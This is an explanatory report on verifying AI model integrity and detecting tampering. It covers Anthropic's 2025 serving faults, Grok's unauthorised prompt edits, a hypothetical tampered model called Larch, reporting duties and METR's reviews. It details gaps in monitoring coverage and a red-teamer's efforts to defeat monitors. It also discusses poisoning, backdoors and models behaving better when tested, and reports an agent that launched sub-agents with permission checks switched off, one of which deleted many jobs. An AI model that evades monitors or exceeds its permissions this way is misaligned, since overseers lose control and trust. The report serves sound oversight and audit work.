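The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers meant for very long conversations. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic shared work among servers increased the number affected. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

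The wrong setting caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters. The compiler bug was a separate fault. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround because its software sometimes dropped the most likely token. In August, engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in the method for finding the most likely tokens. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on.

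Anthropic had run benchmarks, made spot checks and tried changes on small groups first. These missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. The early routing fault was also too rare to change average accuracy noticeably. If misrouted requests were 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, a 0.8% fault would lower overall accuracy from 90% to 89.84%. By the formula above, detecting that drop would take about 560,000 questions per sample. Even in the worst hour, detecting the fault would have taken about 1,600 questions per sample.

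Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about, and symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic also had no clear way to link the complaints to its recent changes, so it didn't at first connect the rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's change. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the causes.

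Anthropic had made the changes itself, so this was not tampering. A dated log of every change to the service, read alongside the complaints, would have helped more than comparing hashes of the weights. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters. It also promised to continuously evaluate quality on the live service and to build better tools for investigating complaints.

### Grok's system prompt

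Customers could easily have mistaken the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 for a new model or a software fault. xAI said the edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Users noticed before xAI announced anything. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that the company did not explain how someone could make the change or why it at first went unnoticed.

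xAI promised three remedies, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

xAI did publish prompts, as The Decoder (2025) confirms. This lets outsiders examine the text that xAI says it uses, but they can't compare it with the text on its servers. An attacker who changed only the live prompt would leave the published one looking correct. xAI could narrow this gap by having its servers sign a hash of the active prompt with each response, though customers would then have to trust the servers.

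Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified prompt reached Grok's users on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees. It blamed the third, in which Grok posted antisemitic messages in July, on a bad update. The remedies promised in May therefore did not prevent another harmful change within two months. Requiring review of edits may stop a rogue employee, but it does little if reviewers approve a bad update.

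### Finding the cause in Larch

Suppose the bank reports on 20 October that Larch has begun rejecting most loan applicants from one district. The company should take the affected servers out of service but leave them switched on, because a restart would erase the weights in GPU memory. It should copy those weights, along with the active prompt, adapters, settings and recent responses, and stop the automatic deletion of logs. It should then hash the copies and send the hashes to an outside party. Somebody who doesn't administer the servers should take part, in case an administrator is responsible.

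The investigators then compare what was running with what the company had approved.

| What they find | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Weights differ from the signed version | A model swap, a bad copy or a memory error | Access logs and the GPU's error counts |
| A recently approved software change | A faulty update, as at Anthropic | Whether undoing the change restores the old answers |
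| A prompt or setting that nobody approved | Tampering, as xAI reported, or a skipped procedure | Who made the change, and what else that account did |
| The name now points to a new version | An ordinary release, as with GPT-4 | Whether the company told its customers |
| No difference at all | Chance, different questions from users, a false record, or behaviour present since training | A repeat of the test, then the training records |

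In this case, the weights in GPU memory match their signed hashes. But when the investigators repeat the conversion from the approved 8-bit file on a clean machine, they get different weights. Somebody altered the conversion program on 6 October, and engineers rushing out an update skipped the usual check of repeating the conversion on a second machine, so the company itself signed the altered weights.

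The last trustworthy version is the one that ran before 6 October, even though the bank noticed nothing until two weeks later. Because the tampering may begin well before the first complaint, the investigators have to work backwards through the records to a version whose hashes and approvals all match, then test that version for the behaviour in question.

### Tracing the damage and restoring the service

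For two weeks, other systems may have used the altered Larch or its answers. The company searches its lineage records for adapters and other models made from the altered version. The 4-bit download is unaffected because it came from an earlier file. The company also searches its training manifests for examples that the altered version wrote or scored. It should withdraw any that are queued for training Larch 1.1, even those that look harmless, because they could pass on the altered model's traits through subliminal learning. Any code that the altered Larch wrote or approved also needs a new review.

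Before the company restores the service by reloading the approved 8-bit file on every server, it has to rebuild the altered conversion program from reviewed code, cancel the credentials that the attacker used, and close the route by which they got in. If the altered program is still in place, it will make the same changes to the restored weights.

The same problem arises in training. If somebody poisoned a dataset in August, the company can go back to July's checkpoint, but the model will learn from the poisoned data again if training resumes on the same dataset. A corrupted reward model would also keep rewarding the behaviour the company had just removed. The data, code and reward models have to be clean before training resumes. If the company has no checkpoint from before the poisoning, it may have to retrain the model from the start.

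After rolling back the model, the company repeats the bank's test and compares the restored model's answers with samples from before 6 October. It should also use new prompts, since the attacker may know the old ones. It can then send the restored model a small share of requests, recompute many of the responses, and increase the share if the recomputed responses match the originals. It keeps a copy of the altered weights under restricted access for study.

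The company should warn the bank on the day it confirms the problem, without waiting for the full explanation. The notice needs to give the affected version's identifier and the dates it ran, so the bank can review every loan decision from that period. Anyone who built on the altered version needs the same information. If investigators later find that the tampering began before 6 October, the company has to extend the dates and tell everyone again.

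### Reporting duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines for a first report:

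| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days |

If Larch falls under Article 55, the altered conversion program would probably count under the code as a serious cybersecurity breach. Rejecting applicants from one district might also breach laws against discrimination. Article 73 of the Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems, such as a firm that builds a credit-scoring tool on Larch, to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. This requirement is among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed until at least December 2027.

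California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of such incidents includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. The attack on Larch's loan decisions would not meet that condition. If the attacker also obtained customers' personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would normally require a report to the data-protection authority within 72 hours.

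Anthropic's faults of 2025 would probably not have triggered any of these duties, because they made answers worse but caused no reported harm of the kinds listed. A customer who wants to be told about such changes should ask for a contract term that sets a deadline for notice and requires the provider to keep the relevant logs.

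## Reviewing a developer's evidence from outside

A bank that uses Larch for loan decisions may not want to rely on the company to report problems. It can hire a reviewer to examine the evidence for the company's claim that nobody changed the listed files between 1 March and 30 September 2026 except through the recorded approval process. The attacker altered the conversion program on 6 October, after the period the claim covers, so the attack doesn't contradict the claim, but it gives the bank a reason to ask whether engineers were already skipping checks in September.

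### Four grades of evidence

The reviewer can grade evidence by how hard it would be for the company to mislead someone with it.

| Grade | What supports the statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The company's word | "Our servers run only approved prompts" |
| Internal record | Something the company wrote down at the time and still controls | The approval log for training code |
| Repeatable check | A test that other people can run again | Hashing the 4-bit download |
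| Independent verification | An outsider with no stake in the result ran the test on evidence it chose | An auditor repeats training segments picked by lottery |

The grade applies to the evidence about a control, so a poor control can still get a high grade. For example, if an outsider plants 100 bad documents and the filters miss 40, the bank has independent verification that the filters are weak. An internal record is stronger evidence if someone outside the company holds a copy.

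### Carrying out the review

The reviewer should get the claim in writing, with the hash of every listed file, before looking at any evidence. Otherwise the company can adjust the claim to suit what the reviewer finds. The reviewer should also compare the claim with earlier versions. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Until May 2025, the policy's security standard for more dangerous models explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them.

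Next, the reviewer picks versions from the servers' own list of what they ran and traces each one back. For the 8-bit release, the reviewer starts with the weights in GPU memory and works back through the signed conversion record, the final checkpoint, a randomly chosen training job, the job's code and approvals, and the source of one document that job read. The hashes have to match at every step, and the first mismatch marks where the evidence ends. The reviewer should also follow a few rejected requests forward to check that the changes never reached a training run.

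Software can compare every hash, so the reviewer needs to sample only for questions that take judgement, such as whether an approver understood the change. If the reviewer studies 60 random approvals and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all approvals are bad. Out of 3,000 approvals, nearly 150 could still be bad, so the reviewer should read every change to the reward models and the logging system.

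The company should also hand over records of its failed checks and exceptions, including rejected signatures, emergency restarts, overrides and abandoned tests. If it has none after seven months, it probably wasn't recording them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, learned of two problems while preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic told METR privately that a scan of training environments for harmful incentives had failed to run on 4% of them, and that people had checked those environments less formally. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment that tested whether Claude could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The flaws probably made Claude look more capable than it was, but learning of them made METR slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the other experiments.

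At Larch's company, the exception is the training job from July that had no logged approval. An engineer had restarted a crashed run at night, and the second person reviewed the decision three days later instead of the next day. The run resumed from the right checkpoint with the approved settings, so no listed file changed and the claim holds. The late review still belongs in the outside reviewer's findings.

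A reviewer has to test all of a control to find out whether it works. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that an AI supervisor had caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks by coding agents. But for most employees, the supervisor ran on "at least 10%" of code edits and commands. If it ran on exactly 10% of actions, it would flag a single-action attack about 9% of the time. The true figure is higher because the supervisor also reads the earlier actions in a session. A second model then discarded common false alarms from about 10,000 flags a week, and Anthropic had not tested how many real attacks that model would discard. A researcher read summaries of the remaining flags and about 20 full transcripts. The bank's reviewer should therefore plant attacks at the start of such a process and count how many reach a person.

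ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, describes how a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. By August, Anthropic was monitoring all traffic from some common agent tools. But its monitor that reads both prompts and answers covered only 0.2% of the other internal traffic in which models used tools, so it had a 1-in-500 chance of checking any one malicious exchange there.

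Finally, the reviewer needs evidence that the company didn't select, such as the cloud provider's bills, the contractor's own logs, complaints from users and interviews without managers present. For example, a reviewer who asked only for monitoring logs would have missed an incident in Anthropic's August report. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic learned of these agents from the missing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

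A count of incidents also means little unless the reader knows where the company looked. In August 2026, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, published a letter complaining that Anthropic had not released its logs of three incidents in which its models hacked other companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, the office asked which dates, models and types of test were covered by the 141,006 runs that Anthropic had searched, and whether Anthropic could say there were no other incidents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). It also asked which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach. The bank should ask Larch's company the same questions.

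### Larch's evidence, graded

Suppose the review takes place in November 2026 and produces these results.

| Part of Larch | What the reviewer obtained | Grade | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Recomputed the dataset's root, which matched the one published before training | Independent verification that nobody changed the data; assertion that it was sound when collected | Poison in the original pages |
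| Pre-training run | Repeated 20 of 1,000 segments, and all matched | Independent verification of those 20; internal record for the other 980 | Tampering in a segment that nobody repeated |
| Fine-tuning | Log of authors, reviewers and batches | Internal record | Examples that look harmless one at a time |
| Reinforcement learning | Ratings, code versions and the late review in July | Internal record | Raters working together |
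| Final checkpoint | Hashed the file at the company's offices; it matched the signature and the last training record | Independent verification | A false training record |
| 8-bit hosted release | The company's own recomputed responses and attestations | Internal record | Who had physical access to the servers |
| 4-bit download | Hashed the public copy; read the company's record of repeating the compression | Repeatable check of the file; internal record of the compression | Harmful behaviour that only the compressed version shows |
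| Prompt, tokenizer, adapters, classifiers | List of approved versions; the company had deleted the servers' records after 30 days | Internal record of the approvals; assertion that the servers used only approved versions | Any edit made directly on a server |

Averaging these grades would be a mistake, because an attacker needs only one weak row. The company claimed that every prompt in use was on its approved list, but it gave the bank no evidence for that part beyond its own statement. The company can drop that part of its claim for this period and keep the servers' records longer next time, which would take very little effort. A better grade for the hosted release would take more work, since an outsider would have to repeat the conversion and recompute a sample of responses.

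The grades in two rows could improve without new technology if the company let the reviewer reread a random sample of the fine-tuning examples and rescore some of the stored answers from reinforcement learning. Companies often refuse because this material is valuable to competitors, so these grades partly reflect how much the company is willing to show.

### Anthropic's two risk reports

The risk reports Anthropic published in February and August 2026 are mainly about catastrophic risks, so they cover tampering only where it might contribute to one.

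| Subject | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering by people | Weight security excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers | The same exclusions |
| Tampering by models | Considers backdoors in code and poisoned training data; rates the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" | Considers the same routes; rates the risk "low" |
| Versions | Lists models by category | Covers released models and two unreleased ones, "Model 1" and "Model 2" |
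| Security controls for weights | Ten, with some details of two-person approval redacted | Ten, with caveats on six redacted |

The public evidence about a developer's controls on its staff is mostly assertion. Anthropic says that its security monitoring looks for malicious insiders as well as outside attackers, and that it has tried to align its security programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and other standards. A customer should ask for the auditor's SOC 2 report and check whether it covers the training systems.

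The evidence about models is fuller, because Anthropic gives its reasoning and some test results. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident" than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in ability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) raises a fair objection to relying on the absence of alarms. Anthropic found the three hacking incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted a search, so thezvi doubts that its monitoring would notice serious misbehaviour.

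A list of model versions by category is enough to discuss general risks but not to trace tampering. One category in February's list covers internal models that write training data or score answers in reinforcement learning. Even a weak model that scores another model's answers could do a lot of damage if someone had altered it, so an integrity reviewer would want the hash of each such model. Anthropic reasons that many of the models it lists pose little risk because they are weak or rarely used, which makes sense for a model acting on its own but does not account for tampering with a model used to train others.

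Product names can't replace those hashes. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model in its system card, the document that accompanies a release. According to ai.rud.is, they have identical weights, and Fable 5 has more classifiers that block dangerous requests. Comparing the weights would therefore not show which product a server was running. The card has a dated list of corrections, including one to a risk rating in its summary, so reviewers should note which edition they read.

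Anthropic has announced an inference-verification prototype for deployed weights, but this is only an assertion until the company publishes a detection rate or lets an outsider test the prototype. In October 2026, Anthropic also added goals for the physical security of its data centres, which matter because an attacker with physical access can defeat hardware attestation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, all developers show that even employees with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use AI to cause a catastrophe. Developers should also account for the possibility that models have been modified without authorisation. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard regardless of what its competitors do.

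Some evidence from other developers can be graded the same way. NVIDIA's signatures on its published models count as a repeatable check, and the system prompts xAI publishes count as an assertion about what its servers run. Google DeepMind's security levels mainly concern theft, so a bank can learn little from them about whether anyone altered the weights.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides outside evidence on four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested their internal models and reviewed unpublished information, looking for AI agents that might deliberately cause harm inside these companies. This evidence is relevant to tampering by models, but METR did not audit whether employees could alter the weights or whether customers received the right ones.

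### What METR saw and where it disagreed

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the most detailed public example of an outsider examining a developer's confidential evidence. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the full report, a draft of an internal critique and samples of test data. It interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had made a whistleblowing complaint. It also had Anthropic answer a checklist of the assumptions that mattered most but could not publish the answers.

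An earlier draft of METR's review had 17 minor and six significant criticisms. The published version had nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its report in response to the review. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but thought Anthropic might be too confident that monitoring would reveal bad intentions, since a model could act on them without stating them in its reasoning.

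For the 2026 review, of Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw the unredacted report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed with the overall conclusion, that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two main disagreements were about the evidence:

- Claude might recognise when it was being tested and behave better, which would weaken the results of the alignment tests.
- Anthropic's limits on what Claude could do by itself relied mainly on a small survey of employees, who might not notice new abilities.

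METR accepted Anthropic's case that Claude was unlikely to plant backdoors in code. It "mostly" agreed that Claude was unlikely to poison future models' training data, but found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning. METR also said that its overall confidence came partly from Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are poor evidence against a backdoor that has not yet been triggered.

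METR's agreement with Anthropic's report doesn't extend to tampering by people, because the report covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions and leaves out threats that involve deliberate harm by humans. A bank that cited METR's review as evidence that nobody had altered Claude would be misusing the review.

METR has since also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for, among other things, overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. That criticism has little to do with integrity, but METR again published two reviews, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. Readers of any outside review need to know which version the reviewer saw.

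### Redaction

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact text for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, and to avoid helping people cause harm. It has promised to mark every redaction in its risk reports and to try to explain each one briefly. METR found five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property, though METR considered one of these commercially sensitive instead. METR thought that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage.

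Security details are the hardest case for disclosure. A developer that publishes the gaps in its monitoring shows attackers where to start, and a future model may learn about those gaps from its training data. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic withheld specific monitoring weaknesses partly to keep them out of search engines and training data. That is a good reason to withhold details of how someone could evade a control.

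The risk of helping attackers doesn't justify leaving readers unable to tell which controls have known problems. In August, Anthropic listed ten controls on weights but didn't say which six had caveats, so an outsider can't fully rely on any of them. In most cases, a developer could publish the share of planted attacks that each control caught and the date of its last test without explaining how to get past it. If even that would help an attacker, a reviewer could read the caveats in confidence and publish a judgement on whether they change the conclusion.

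Larch's company could also publish a hash of its full report alongside the redacted one. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but a reviewer could use it to confirm which version they had read, and a court or regulator that later obtained the full report could check that nobody had rewritten it.

### Confidential reviewers, embedded evaluators and public proofs

A confidential reviewer can read logs and contracts that the company would not publish, but the public has to trust the reviewer's judgement. Anthropic's policy bars reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in the company and allows them to publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The policy requires an outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the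 research organisation GovAI, calls this "a very high bar". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern Anthropic, can also request a review, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

The company's control over disclosure also matters. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026) says that participants in METR's study of four developers could decide which confidential evidence METR published but could not edit its conclusions. METR partly addressed this by stating that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report. The bank's reviewer should insist on the right to make or withhold the same statement.

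Embedded evaluators work inside the company for longer periods. They are well suited to testing approvals and logs because they could look at a failed check on the day it happens and ask for records that nobody had prepared for them. But they may come to share their colleagues' assumptions, and the company can end their access. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such work, including how to fund evaluators and protect their independence. To check a model's integrity, evaluators would also need permission to plant test attacks, since documents alone would not show whether the controls work.

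Public cryptographic evidence, such as the signature on the 4-bit download or a proof that the hosted Larch used the committed weights, requires the least trust in people. But it can't show whether two approvers acted on one manager's orders or whether a training example was malicious. Larch's company should publish signatures and hashes for its files, give its logs to confidential reviewers, and let embedded evaluators test its staff and procedures.

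Procedural audits are narrower than any of these. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its main procedures. The review expressly does not cover whether the outcomes were good. A company could pass by publishing its reports on time even if somebody had tampered with its model.

California's SB 53 addresses integrity by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by people inside or outside the company, and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. These descriptions are unproven until somebody tests them, and the law as passed in 2025 does not require an independent audit. A bank that wants an audit has to include it in its contract, along with the reviewer's right to choose the sample.
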